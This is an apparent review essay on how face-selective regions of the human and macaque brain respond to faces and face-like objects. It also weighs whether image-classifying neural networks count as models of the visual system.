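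The patient also reported that the objects looked the same as before. Researchers can use the pattern of activity in regions like this one to partly work out what kind of non-face object a person is looking at. If the brain used that information to see shoes or balls, a model that mentioned only faces would omit part of what the region does. Schalk and colleagues took the patient's report as evidence that the brain does not use the information. They warned against assuming that information affects behaviour just because scientists can decode it from a region.

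But this is one patient's description of what he saw, and he may not have noticed small changes. The current also excites many cells at once, unlike the pattern of activity a shoe normally produces. Disrupting that pattern more selectively might have affected how he saw the shoe.

In an earlier case with a different patient, stimulation distorted a real face but did not make the patient see faces that were not there. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, stimulated the patient's right fusiform gyrus while he was looking at Parvizi. According to Medical Xpress (2012), the patient saw Parvizi's features droop and told him, "You were someone else." Other objects in the room looked normal. Nothing happened when the researchers pressed the button without delivering a current, or when they stimulated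 nearby sites. Discover notes that Schalk and colleagues hardly discuss the difference between the two cases.

If the facephenes are typical, they help explain misfires. The patient saw a face because of activity in the region that no real face had caused. An object such as an electrical socket should therefore also make people see a face if it produces similar activity.

### Objects that look like faces

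Seeing faces in objects is called *pareidolia*. In *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings*, Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) studied it in 44 epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in their brains for clinical reasons. The electrodes had 2,695 recording contacts in the visual areas on the underside of the brain.

The patients watched six pictures a second. Every sixth picture was a human face in some sequences and an object that looked like a face in others, and the rest were ordinary objects. Activity common to all the pictures therefore repeated six times a second, while activity that distinguished the faces or face-like objects from the ordinary objects repeated once a second, so the researchers could separate the two by frequency. Some of the face-like objects belonged to the same categories as the ordinary ones and differed from them only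 in looking like faces.

Cerrahoğlu and colleagues found 753 electrode contacts whose signals distinguished human faces from ordinary objects and 182 whose signals distinguished face-like objects from ordinary ones. Of these 182, 162 also distinguished human faces, and the other 20 were scattered. In the lateral fusiform gyrus, where the face area lies, 98 contacts distinguished human faces, and 39 of those also distinguished face-like objects. Only one contact there distinguished face-like objects but not human faces. These results suggest that the brain has no separate region for pareidolia, the perception of faces in objects.

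At the electrode contacts that responded differently to both faces and face-like objects than to ordinary objects, the increase over the ordinary-object response was on average 27% as large for face-like objects as for faces. In the lateral fusiform gyrus, the two responses started at nearly the same time, about 126 milliseconds after a face appeared and 136 milliseconds after a face-like object did, and they rose and fell together. The early start counts against the idea that the region responds to face-like objects only after higher brain areas have interpreted them as faces.

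Each contact averages the activity of very many neurons, so these recordings can't show that the same cells respond to both faces and sockets. Laurent, Jacques and colleagues (2025) recorded single cells in the human face area in *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron*. Most of these cells fired more for faces than for objects, but the study did not include face-like objects.

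The 27% average could mean that every face-like object produces about a quarter of the response to a face, or that a face-like object produces a full response when the person sees a face in it and none when they don't. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues could not tell which, because the patients were watching a small cross for colour changes and did not report whether they saw faces. If the response to face-like objects is always weaker, the rest of the brain could use that difference to tell sockets from faces. If the response is all or nothing, the region's activity tracks whether the person sees a face, even when no face is there.

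### How a fact about the world becomes a model of the brain

Richmond's defence of the face model starts from a general account of why scientists describe things as representing other things. Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. They might treat its electrical states as standing for numbers and guess that it adds them. They can then use addition, a relation among numbers, to model how some electrical states cause others.

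Richmond finds the same strategy in research on the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that moves in a slot, in terms of the uneven motion of the moon. They are using facts about the moon as a model of the gears. His argument about the face area can be set out in the same way:

1. In the world, the visible features of a thing, such as its edges and colours, are systematically related to whether it is a face.
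2. The visual system reliably goes from brain states that correlate with those features to a state of the face area that correlates with the presence of a face.
3. The relation in the world is therefore a good rough model of the causal relation in the brain.
4. Describing the area as representing faces tells researchers which brain states to match with which features of the world. It also suggests finer models, which describe the steps in between.
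5. The match is imperfect, but researchers mainly want to explain successful recognition, so they can leave out many failures and include only the instructive ones.

At the last step, the word "misrepresentation" labels the cases that a model might leave out. A *misrepresentation* occurs when a state arises in the absence of the thing it stands for. Richmond compares the label to mineralogists' use of "imperfect" for a crystal that departs from the standard form of its mineral. Mineralogists can usually ignore a crystal's flaws, but they may study them if they are informative.

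Richmond thinks that researchers should ask what the response to a perfect fake face reveals about the causes of face recognition, rather than whether someone who takes the fake for a real face has misrepresented it. Philosophers might debate the second question, but the account does not depend on a theory of what representation is. Pareidolia is informative about the causes of face recognition. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, for example, includes face-like objects and matched ordinary ones in a set of 40 kinds of picture for testing models of the face and place areas.

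### Which errors matter: an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers show someone 1,000 pictures, of which 200 show faces, 40 show objects that look like faces and 760 show other objects. The face area responds to 190 of the faces and to 24 non-faces, 20 of which are face-like. The table shows how often three models correctly predict whether it responds. The face model predicts that the area responds only to faces, the pattern model predicts that it responds to anything that looks like a face, including real faces, and the third model predicts that it never responds.

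| Pictures | Number | Area responds | Face model correct | Pattern model correct | "Never" model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 200 | 190 | 190 | 190 | 10 |
| Face-like objects | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Other objects | 760 | 4 | 756 | 756 | 756 |
| Total | 1,000 | 214 | 966 | 966 | 786 |

The face model is correct for 96.6% of the pictures, but even the "never" model is correct for 78.6%, because most of the pictures are not faces. The difference is clearer among the 214 responses, of which the face model predicts 190 and the "never" model predicts none.

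The fusiform face area responds to 95% of the faces and 3% of the non-faces, and the face model's 34 errors hardly affect that contrast. A model that got those 34 cases right would be more accurate, but it would not better explain why the area responds to most faces and to few other things.

The face model doesn't explain why the area failed to respond to ten of the faces. Whether this matters depends on whether the area would miss the same faces again. If the person was drowsy and the area misses any given face one time in 20, it should respond to nine or all ten of those faces on a second showing. If it misses the same ten again, something about those pictures is responsible. Perhaps they all show faces in profile, in which case a good model of face recognition should include the angle of the head.

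The face model scores 96.6% overall, but it is wrong about half of the 40 face-like objects, which is no better than chance. Those pictures matter most for explaining why the area responds to a socket.

The pattern model has the same overall score, because the two models disagree only about the face-like objects and each is right about 20 of them. The tie depends on which pictures the researchers chose. If the set had included only 30 face-like objects and the area had responded to the same 20, the pattern model would have been correct for 976 pictures and the face model for 966. With 60 face-like objects and the same 20 responses, the pattern model would have dropped to 946. The overall score therefore can't show what the area represents.

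The example also treats a response as all-or-nothing. Suppose a typical face-like object always produces 27% of the extra activity that a face produces. Researchers will record a misfire if they count anything above 20% as a response, but not if they set the threshold at 50%.

### Whether the argument excuses any failure

What counts as a misrepresentation depends on which model one accepts, so researchers can't defend a model just by calling the responses it fails to predict misrepresentations. On the face model, the area misrepresents a socket that looks like a face when it responds to it. On the pattern model, that response is correct, and a failure to respond would be the misrepresentation.

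Some models fit too poorly to be defended in this way. If the area represented cups and its responses to faces were misrepresentations, almost every response would be a failure, and there would be no striking success with cups to explain. This objection rules out the cup model but not the pattern model.

Richmond relies on ordinary scientific grounds to choose between closer rivals, such as fit with an animal's other behaviour. His example is the hippocampus, which helps animals navigate. Some of its cells respond when the animal is in a particular place, but its activity also correlates with the direction the animal intends to turn. A model could therefore describe the hippocampus as representing either the animal's current location or its intended direction.

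Richmond favours location as the explanation, because mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn. If a mouse drifts towards the left wall before it turns left, cells that respond only to the left side of the corridor will be active before each left turn. Researchers could test this by comparing runs in which the mouse is in exactly the same spot but about to turn in different directions. If the cells respond only to location, their activity should be the same.

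Richmond cites Euston and McNaughton (2006) for this, but their study was of the medial prefrontal cortex in rats. The example therefore works better as an illustration of his reasoning than as evidence about the hippocampus.

The location model, combined with a fact about how mice move, explains why the awkward correlation exists. The face model does less well by this standard, because it classes the response to the socket as an error without explaining why a socket causes it and a plain wall doesn't. The pattern model explains both the successes and the errors, since faces and some sockets share the pattern, so it looks like the better account of what triggers the area.

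Defenders of the pattern model need a way to decide which objects are face-like that doesn't depend on the face area's response. If "face-like" just means "excites the face area", their model can't be wrong. For this, Cerrahoğlu and colleagues used pictures that people had rated as face-like beforehand. A model that predicts responses directly from the picture, like the one Ratan Murty and colleagues built, avoids the problem.

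The recordings of face-like objects also limit what a model of the area can leave out. On Strevens's account of idealisation, a model can omit the response to a face-like object only if the cause of that response makes no difference to the response being explained. Faces and face-like objects produce responses at many of the same electrode contacts, with nearly the same time course, which suggests that the responses share causes. Researchers can therefore ignore pareidolia if they only want to explain why the area responds more to faces than to houses, but probably not if they want to explain how it recognises a face.

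Another rival account is that the fusiform face area reflects expertise. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes a long dispute between researchers who hold this view and those who think the region is specific to faces. Both views predict strong responses to faces, because people have more practice with faces than with almost anything else. On the expertise view, the region should also respond to birds in a keen birdwatcher, and this response would not be a misfire. Studies of bird and car experts have found effects of this kind.

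Other researchers trained volunteers to tell apart Greebles, invented objects that were new to them. But Greebles may excite the region because they look like faces, in which case the result does not support the expertise account. Richmond accepts that if neuroscientists came to see face recognition as one case of expert recognition, they would count different responses as errors. His argument therefore allows researchers to reclassify errors as the evidence changes, but not to dismiss a result as irrelevant after finding it inconvenient.

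### Explaining the response or describing its success

A deeper worry is that the face model may not explain anything, however few errors it makes. If someone asks why people recognise faces so well, it seems unhelpful to reply that their brains reliably infer from a face's features that it is a face. The model might only summarise recognition, as Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits without explaining why it emits them.

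The comparison is not entirely fair because the presence of a face, unlike the whole number n in Balmer's formula, is a cause of the response. Activity in the region increases when researchers replace a picture of a house with a picture of a face. But this swap also changes the shapes and colours in the picture. Face-like objects help to separate these causes because they have some of the same shapes without being faces. They produce some extra activity, so the visible pattern itself must cause part of the response. A real face may produce more because it has more of the pattern, including the usual colours of skin.

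In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta defends explanations that link a face directly to the brain's response. Any brain activity has a long chain of causes, including the object, the light reaching the eye and the activity of many earlier neurons. Researchers who want to know how the brain makes intelligent action possible care most about the object. Describing the fusiform face area as representing faces lets them focus on that cause and leave out the intermediate steps.

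Chirimuuta compares this to Ernst Mayr's distinction between two explanations of why a warbler sets off on migration. One cites a change in the bird's hormones, and the other cites the food at its destination, which explains why the habit evolved. Both can be true, and a biologist interested in evolution may reasonably leave out the hormones. Ratan Murty and colleagues give a related reason for keeping the word "face" even though their fitted model predicts better. They say that psychologists and biologists want theories about things that matter to people, and a list of numerical weights doesn't refer to such things.

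This defence works for successful recognition, but not for pareidolia. When someone sees a face in an electrical socket, no face is there to cause the response. Saying that the region represents a face describes what the person sees, but not what caused the response. To explain the response, researchers have to look at the intermediate steps that the simpler explanation left out.

Explaining how the brain succeeds in recognising faces also requires describing the steps between input and output. Richmond distinguishes a model that covers only the input and output from a "thoroughly representational" explanation, which also describes the steps between them in terms of things in the world. For faces, these steps might include finding the eyes, nose and mouth and then checking their arrangement. The input-output model can explain why the region responded to one picture and not another, but only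 the more detailed model could explain how the brain recognises faces, and only if the brain really goes through steps like these.

There is little evidence from humans that the face area has special steps for eyes, noses and mouths. The evidence that eyes and noses matter comes from a model fitted to brain responses, and Ratan Murty and colleagues leave the full sequence of computations to later work. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives a reason to doubt that the steps are specific to faces. It describes artificial networks trained to predict the responses of several brain regions, each of which responds most strongly to one category of picture. When researchers removed a region's preferred category from the training pictures, the network usually still came to respond most strongly to it. This suggests that general visual features, which other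 things share with faces, could produce the preference. The face area may not work like these networks, but if it does, a finer model with those special steps would be wrong, while the rough model could still be as accurate as before.

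## Monkey face cells and when misfires count against a model

The human recordings by Cerrahoğlu and colleagues did not show whether the same cells respond to faces and to sockets. In macaque monkeys, researchers can record from hundreds of single cells at once. The inferotemporal cortex, the part of a macaque's brain that recognises objects, contains several *face patches*, small areas where many neurons fire more for faces than for other things. These include the middle lateral patch (ML) and the anterior medial patch (AM), which lies further forward and responds slightly later.

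A face cell can also respond to things other than faces. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* counts a cell as face-selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to bodies and fruits, so a cell that responds to fruit half as strongly as to faces can qualify. But the preference for faces is real, and it also appears when monkeys view natural scenes. In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, monkeys looked at 700 photographs of animals, people, sports, food and other things, most of them without a prominent face. In all four monkeys with electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, the recorded cells responded most strongly, on average, to the photographs with prominent faces. Any rival to the face model has to account for its success here.

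### Two models of a face cell

According to the face-specific model, face cells carry out operations that the brain uses only for faces. One reason to believe this is that people are best at telling one nose or pair of eyes from another when they see them in a whole, upright face. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a gate, in which the brain first determines whether a picture shows a face and analyses its features in detail only if it does.

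On the general model, face cells respond to visual features that any object can have but that faces happen to have strongly. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* uses an imaginary "tennis neuron" to distinguish this from responding to a category. The neuron responds to a category if it fires for a racket and a ball but not for a lemon, and to appearance if it fires for the ball and the lemon but not for the racket.

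The general model has a simple mathematical form, which Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, first proposed for faces alone. They described each face by a list of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. They found that a face cell's firing rate is proportional to how far the face lies along one particular direction in that space, the cell's *preferred axis*. Later researchers extended the idea to all objects:

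r = **c** · **f**

Here r is the cell's response, **f** lists the object's features, and **c** gives the direction of the axis. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose that there are only two features, roundness and dark spots, and that each object is scored relative to the average object. An invented cell fires 10 times a second for the average object, and its rate depends on the two scores:

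r = 10 + 2 × roundness + 3 × spots

| Object | Roundness | Spots | Firing rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Wall clock | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Electrical socket | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Spanner | −2 | −1 | 3 |

On a graph of the two features, the preferred axis goes two steps towards roundness for every three towards spots. The clock and the socket are equally far along it, so the cell responds equally to both. The face is furthest along, so the cell seems to be a face cell, although the formula has no term for faces.

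The general model makes two predictions that the face-specific model gives no reason to expect. First, someone who recorded only the responses to the clock, the socket and the spanner could work out the three numbers in the formula and correctly predict a rate of 30 for the face. Second, the same axis should predict which faces make the cell fire more. A face that scores 3 on both features should produce a rate of 25, lower than the first face's 30. If the cell fires more for this face than for the first, a single axis can't describe the cell's responses.

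### Predicting the misfires from ordinary objects

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) tested the first prediction in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They recorded from neurons in and around macaque face patches while the monkeys viewed hundreds of objects. The neurons gave graded responses to non-faces, and the pattern of these responses predicted how strongly the neurons favoured faces. The pattern also carried information about the neurons' tuning that responses to faces did not provide. Colour and simple shape properties didn't account for the link between non-face responses and face preference, so the relevant features must be more complicated than roundness and spots.

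In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that took the activity of particular neurons as its guide and generated images to drive them strongly. Among natural pictures, face cells were more active for those that people rated as more face-like. The generated images also excited the cells strongly, but people gave them low ratings. By contrast, the pictures that Ratan Murty and colleagues generated for their model of the human face area did look like faces. But that model predicted the average response of a whole region, which may hide the odder preferences of individual cells.

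Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) studied the misfires in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*. They recorded from eight macaques, at 208 sites in the central inferotemporal cortex and 163 in the anterior. Each site picked up activity from more than one neuron. The monkeys saw 100 pictures of objects with illusory faces and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without them.

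Sharma and colleagues measured preferences with d′, the difference between two average responses divided by the typical spread of responses. A site that averages 30 for faces and 20 for objects, with a spread of 10, has a d′ of 1. Among sites with a d′ above 1 for real faces, the average d′ for illusory faces over matched objects was 0.3 in the central part and 0.53 in the anterior part. Sites with a higher d′ for real faces also had a higher d′ for illusory ones.

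This would fit a face detector that lookalikes sometimes fool, but such a detector should respond most to the pictures in which people most easily see a face. People had rated a second set of 200 illusory faces on this. The ratings explained about 0% of the variation in response between these pictures at face-selective sites in the central part, and about 2% at those in the anterior part.

Sharma and colleagues then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them. People's average rating dropped from 7.2 out of 10 to 1.8. The people who said they never mentally put the pieces back together rated the shuffled pictures no higher than ordinary objects. For the same pictures, the preference in the monkeys' cells kept 37% of its original size in the central part and 57% in the anterior part, compared with 15% for people's ratings.

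The researchers showed the quarters one at a time. Adding up the responses to just the quarters containing the illusion's "eyes" gave 75% of the full picture's d′ in the central part and 78% in the anterior part. On their own, these quarters show parts of objects, such as a hole in a belt or the yolk of an egg, and people rarely saw faces in them.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues built a model of each site using only its responses to ordinary objects, much as someone could work out the invented cell's formula from a clock, a socket and a spanner. The predicted preferences for illusory faces correlated with the measured ones at 0.71 in the central part and 0.76 in the anterior part, and with the measured preferences for real faces at 0.68 and 0.56. A model with many adjustable numbers can often be made to fit misfires after the fact, so it matters that this one predicted responses to a kind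 of picture it had not been fitted to.

These correlations compare sites with one another, so they show that the general model predicts which sites will favour faces, but not that it predicts how a given site will respond to each face. They leave roughly half of the variation between sites unexplained for illusory faces, and more than half for real ones. The features came from an artificial network whose training photographs included some faces, although it had no face category.

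### Responses to where a face ought to be

Some misfires depend on what surrounds an object. For *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) recorded from ML in two macaques. A visual neuron responds mainly to one small part of the view, its *receptive field*. The researchers showed large photographs in many positions, so that different parts of each scene fell on the cells' receptive fields, and mapped which parts excited the cells.

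The cells responded to places where an object hid someone's face, and to people wearing masks, baskets or paper bags over their heads. When Arcaro and colleagues edited photographs so that the same object appeared twice, once above a body and once elsewhere, the cells responded more to the object above the body.

Whether all of these responses are misfires depends on the category that the model assigns to the cells. Someone with a bag over their head still has a face, so the cells' response is correct if the category is "face present" and a misfire if it is "visible face". A response to a box pasted onto a body is a misfire in both cases.

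In its simplest form, neither model predicts the effect, because a cell should respond the same way to the same box in its receptive field wherever the box appears. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that the cells' inputs reflect a lifetime of seeing faces attached to bodies. They found something similar in AlexNet, an artificial network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, none of them faces or bodies. Faces and bodies produced similar activity in the later layers of the trained network, but not in untrained copies. A general model might therefore accommodate the effect if its features described an object's surroundings as well as the object.

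Adding a body below a clear face made no difference to the cells' response, but adding one below a face outline, a face-shaped patch of noise or an unrelated object increased it. The misfires are therefore systematic, yet a model of how the cells respond to clear faces can leave bodies out, because the body is not, in Strevens's terms, a difference-maker for that response. But the tuning that predicts the response to the eye-like parts in Sharma and colleagues' pictures also predicts the preference for real faces, so a model that ignores this tuning probably omits part of what produces the successes.

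Arcaro and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, in which a clear face already excites the cells so much that a body can't excite them further. If so, signals about the body may still reach the cells, and a full description of the cells' inputs would have to include those signals. The evidence comes from only two monkeys. In a patch further back, which the researchers recorded in one of the monkeys, the effects of masks and of objects above bodies were not statistically significant.

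### One cell with two axes

Shi and colleagues tested the general model's second prediction, that one axis should describe a cell's responses to both objects and faces. They showed macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each, while the animals kept their eyes on a small spot. In the main recordings, 310 cells in ML and 153 in AM responded to the pictures. They compared axes in 151 of the ML cells and 76 of the AM cells, chosen because they favoured faces and an axis predicted their responses to new pictures of both kinds.

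The researchers described each picture by the activity it produced in a late layer of AlexNet, reduced to 60 dimensions. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* describes a map of the two most important dimensions of such a space, in which faces, fruits and animals occupy different sectors. Shi and colleagues then calculated two axes for each cell, one from its responses to objects and one from its responses to faces. Under the general model, the two axes should point the same way.

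They did not. On the two-dimensional map, the object axes of the ML cells mostly pointed towards the corner where faces lie (standard deviation 37 degrees), while the face axes pointed in many directions (standard deviation 82 degrees). A cell's face axis could not predict its responses to objects, and its object axis could not predict its responses to faces.

Shi and colleagues found the explanation by calculating the axes separately for successive 20-millisecond slices. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face axis pointed roughly the same way as the object axis, but around 100 milliseconds it changed. In 62% of the ML cells, tuning on the two-dimensional map clearly reversed, so that the faces that had excited a cell most now excited it least. The same happened slightly later in 57% of the AM cells. When the picture showed an object, the axis did not change.

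Averaging over time can hide such a change. Suppose the invented cell fires at a rate of 30 for one face and 25 for another in the first half of its response, then at 20 and 25 in the second half. Its average rate is 25 for both, so it seems unable to tell the faces apart, although its rates differ in each half. Shi and colleagues think this kind of blurring probably explains why the face axes pointed in so many directions when they averaged each response.

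The cells also became sensitive to new features after the switch. One cell began to distinguish faces with close-set eyes and sharp chins from faces with wide-set eyes and round chins. To test whether this new sensitivity helps identify faces, Shi and colleagues trained a program to reconstruct the face from the cells' activity. Early responses gave the best reconstructions when the program used only a few cells, but late responses did when it used many. A program trained on early responses failed completely on late ones, and a program trained on late responses also failed on early ones.

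On their interpretation, the early response helps detect that a face is present, and the late response helps identify whose it is. The gate in the face-specific model would then be a change in what the same cells do.

### What the switch settles

Shi and colleagues say they have resolved a longstanding debate about whether the inferotemporal cortex uses a special code for faces. Shahab Bakhtiari, a psychologist who took no part in the work, calls it a "potential solution" in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026). He says the two theories described the same thing at different times. Johannes Fahrenfort, another outside scientist, accepts that only faces trigger the switch but doubts that it must be a move from detection to discrimination. He thinks it could also be a change in how the brain organises what it sees, or in conscious experience.

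It is hard to tell from this experiment which reading is right, because the monkeys only had to look at a spot. The late responses contain more information about who is in the picture, but, as Schalk and colleagues warned about the human face area, this doesn't show that the brain uses that information. It also hasn't been shown that cells in the human face area switch in the same way.

The two axes could also be a by-product of the feature space. The 60 dimensions captured about 81% of the variation in AlexNet's activity between objects but only 62% between faces, so a cell with one axis in some better space might appear to have two in this one. Shi and colleagues tested this by applying the same analysis to AlexNet's own face-selective units, which have a single axis by construction, and the two axes agreed. They also found the late change in tuning when they used features from a second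 network trained on faces, and saw signs of it in the raw firing rates. The switch is therefore unlikely to be an artefact, but the exact directions of the axes still depend on the features used to describe the pictures.

The result also leaves open what "face-specific" means. Many neurons outside the face patches also changed their axes for the kinds of picture that excited them most, although the change was usually weaker and less consistent. So the late code in face patches may be specific to faces even if the mechanism that produces it is not. Shi and colleagues think connections within each patch cause the switch. Feedback from AM is unlikely to cause it in ML, because AM switches later. But Doris Tsao, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that they "don't have clinching evidence".

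### Noise on one model, evidence on the other

Suppose a face cell responds to an electrical socket. On the face-specific model, the response is a false alarm, and researchers who want to explain successful recognition might leave it out, as Richmond allows them to do with some errors. On the general model, the same response is a measurement that helps determine the cell's axis.

As with the human face area's errors, it matters whether the misfires are systematic. Sharma and colleagues recorded misfires that were. At 266 of the 371 sites, responses to ordinary objects were repeatable enough for the researchers to fit a model, which then predicted preferences for other pictures.

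But a model that leaves out systematic misfires can still be a good idealisation, as the example of bodies below clear faces shows. The case against it is much stronger if another model predicts the misfires and still accounts for the successes. A model in which face cells respond only to eye-like spots would predict many misfires, but it would be a poor replacement if it could not explain why the cells respond most to faces in ordinary photographs.

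The general model passes this test for the early response. It explains why the cells fire for certain objects and why they fire more for faces, which lie far along the same axis. If the face-specific model includes the claim that face cells use a special code from the start, it is wrong about this period, and the misfires are part of the evidence against it.

After about 100 milliseconds, the general model still describes the responses to objects, but its single axis ranks faces wrongly, often in reverse order. Calling the responses to faces noise would be a poor defence of the model, because they are systematic and a model with a separate code for faces predicts them. The general model is therefore a reasonable account of how the cells respond differently to faces and spanners early on, but it is wrong about how they later distinguish one face from another.

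The ideal gas law similarly works in a large container and fails in a small one. But the gas law gets worse gradually, and physicists can calculate the correction. The face cells change their code in less than 20 milliseconds, and researchers then have to replace the old axis rather than adjust it. They have a reason to restrict the general model to the early period that doesn't depend on where the model fails. The population's activity also becomes sparser at about the time the code changes, with a larger share of the response coming from fewer cells.

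We could also use the switch, rather than the size of the response, to decide what counts as a misfire. Shi and colleagues compared the 100 non-faces that excited the cells most with the 100 faces that excited them least. The non-faces produced an average response 1.29 times as large, yet only the faces triggered the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces also triggered it, despite producing weak responses. The cells misfire on many non-faces and miss some faces if we go by the size of the response, but they sort these pictures correctly if we go by the switch.

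Illusory faces triggered the switch, but less strongly than human and monkey faces did. This could mean that the switch is always partial for such pictures, or that it happens only when the monkey sees a face in them. Tsao predicts the second, and the team hopes to test this by training macaques to report when they see a face. If she is right, a cell that responds to a socket without switching is only registering features that sockets share with faces, and the face-specific model is wrong about sockets only when the switch occurs.

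## Artificial networks as models of the visual brain

The researchers who found the switch in macaque face cells used AlexNet only to describe pictures. Cao and Yamins go further and argue that some image-classifying networks are models of how the visual system works, with layers that correspond to successive areas of the brain. Much of the evidence is a score for how well a network's activity predicts the brain's.

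### How the score works

Visual information passes from an area at the back of the brain called V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe the usual comparison, which for macaque IT goes as follows:

1. Researchers show monkeys 2,560 pictures and record the responses at 168 electrodes.
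2. They feed the same pictures to the network and record the activity of every unit in one layer.
3. For each electrode, they use 90% of the pictures to find the weights that best turn the layer's activity into the electrode's response.
4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the other 10%, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
5. They repeat this ten times and divide the result by the highest score that the data allow.

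Each prediction is a weighted sum of the activity of the layer's units, as the general model of a face cell is a weighted sum of an object's features.

The last step allows for noise in the recordings. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) divide the raw correlation by 0.82, the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials, so 0.51 becomes a score of about 0.62.

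Only the predictions for new pictures count as evidence, because an unrestricted fit with 4,096 weights could reproduce almost any set of responses to 1,000 pictures, even random ones.

### Two models of the face area from one layer

In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle built two models of one person's right fusiform face area from the same AlexNet layer. The models differ only in the rule for choosing the weights. The first rule allows negative weights and penalises large ones, which tends to spread the prediction over many units. The second allows only positive weights and pushes most weights to zero, so fewer units contribute. After being fitted to 1,000 pictures, the two models predicted the area's average response to another 1,000 about equally well.

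Prince and colleagues then set the outputs of the 41 units with the largest weights in each model to zero, and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of only 0.149, so either one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Several of the categories most impaired by silencing the second model's units had pictures with faces in them, such as trombones and balance beams. Silencing the first model's units most impaired a set of categories that included container ships and poles.

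If the heavily weighted units correspond to the face area, each result predicts what someone would fail to recognise after damage to that area. At most one can be right. When doctors stimulated the face areas of two patients, the patients saw faces change or appear while objects otherwise looked normal, which fits the second model better. But Prince and colleagues modelled only one person, and their lesions may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the top 41 units contribute a smaller share of the first model's prediction if that prediction is spread over many units.

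The prediction score did not reveal this difference because finding it requires changing the internal states, as it did for the two multiplication programs that questions and answers could not separate. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found a further problem in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They replaced the brain recordings with the activity of known networks and checked whether the usual comparisons identified the right one. Success varied a great deal and depended partly on which pictures they used.

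Huang and colleagues changed a single network's weights in small steps to make it predict IT better or worse, correcting any change in its outputs along the way. Its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, although it still gave its original answer for at least 94% of the pictures. Seven networks of different designs differed by only 0.074 on the same test. The single network's range shrank to 0.039 on pictures and recording sites that they had not used to adjust it, which is still about half the gap between designs. A small lead in the score is therefore weak evidence that one design is more like the brain than another. The experiment also shows that the score measures something about a network's internal activity, since it changed while the outputs barely did.

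### When a network counts as a description of a mechanism

Cao and Yamins keep Kaplan and Craver's demand for a matching mechanism but specify how much detail has to match. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Neuroscientists who study vision already ignore most of the brain's detail. They record how fast neurons fire, and assume that this is what matters for behaviour over a few hundred milliseconds.
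2. A model should use the least detailed description that can still perform the task on new pictures.
3. Researchers should link the model to a brain with the same kind of mapping that links one animal's brain to another's.
4. Some image-classifying networks meet these conditions reasonably well.

The second step limits how much a model can leave out. A model that treated V4 as one unit could not recognise anything from the pixels of a photograph. The third step excludes models that produce the right outputs with the wrong organisation. A network with one enormous layer can approximate whatever a deep network does, but it has no stages to match V4 and IT. Cao and Yamins also reject a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a single neuron. The network is very accurate, but its layers do not correspond to anything inside the cell.

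The best evidence for the fourth step is the order of the layers. In networks trained only to classify objects, late layers predict IT best, middle layers predict V4 best, and early layers resemble V1. Training used no brain recordings, so this order did not come from fitting the networks to the brain. These networks also predicted IT better than models that were given the correct category of every object. The simple face rule is such a model, since it starts from the fact that a picture shows a face. It fails to predict differences among faces, as one would expect if the steps from pixels to category shape the response.

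However, a high score does not guarantee that the layers come in the right order. Prince and colleagues note that Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they match the brain and behaviour, lets any layer stand for any area. The evidence also concerns only matching activity, while Kaplan and Craver's requirement covers causes too. Cao and Yamins can rightly reply that a network that performs the task must have causal steps sufficient for it, but the brain might use different steps. Prince's two models show that a match in activity is a poor guide to the effects of damage.

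### One brain as the standard for another

Cao and Yamins count a network as accurate enough if it predicts a monkey's responses as well as another monkey's brain does. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so even one monkey's brain is an imperfect model of another's. This standard has the advantage that it comes from the differences between animals and not from the modeller's choice.

Cao and Yamins report that the networks' predictions correlate at about 0.7 with responses in IT, and cite unpublished work that puts the correlation between monkeys at about 0.8. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.875, and squaring that shows that the networks explain about 77% of the variation that another monkey could explain. Cao and Yamins give 0.93 and 87%, which do not follow from those two correlations. They say that a complete model would have to close the remaining gap.

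The standard also depends on the kind of mapping. A mapping flexible enough to turn any activity into any other would make every network look like a brain. Cao and Yamins therefore want the strictest kind that still accurately maps one animal's neural activity onto another's. They suggest weighted sums as a first attempt, because pairing neurons one to one is too strict for areas like IT, where experience shapes what each neuron responds to.

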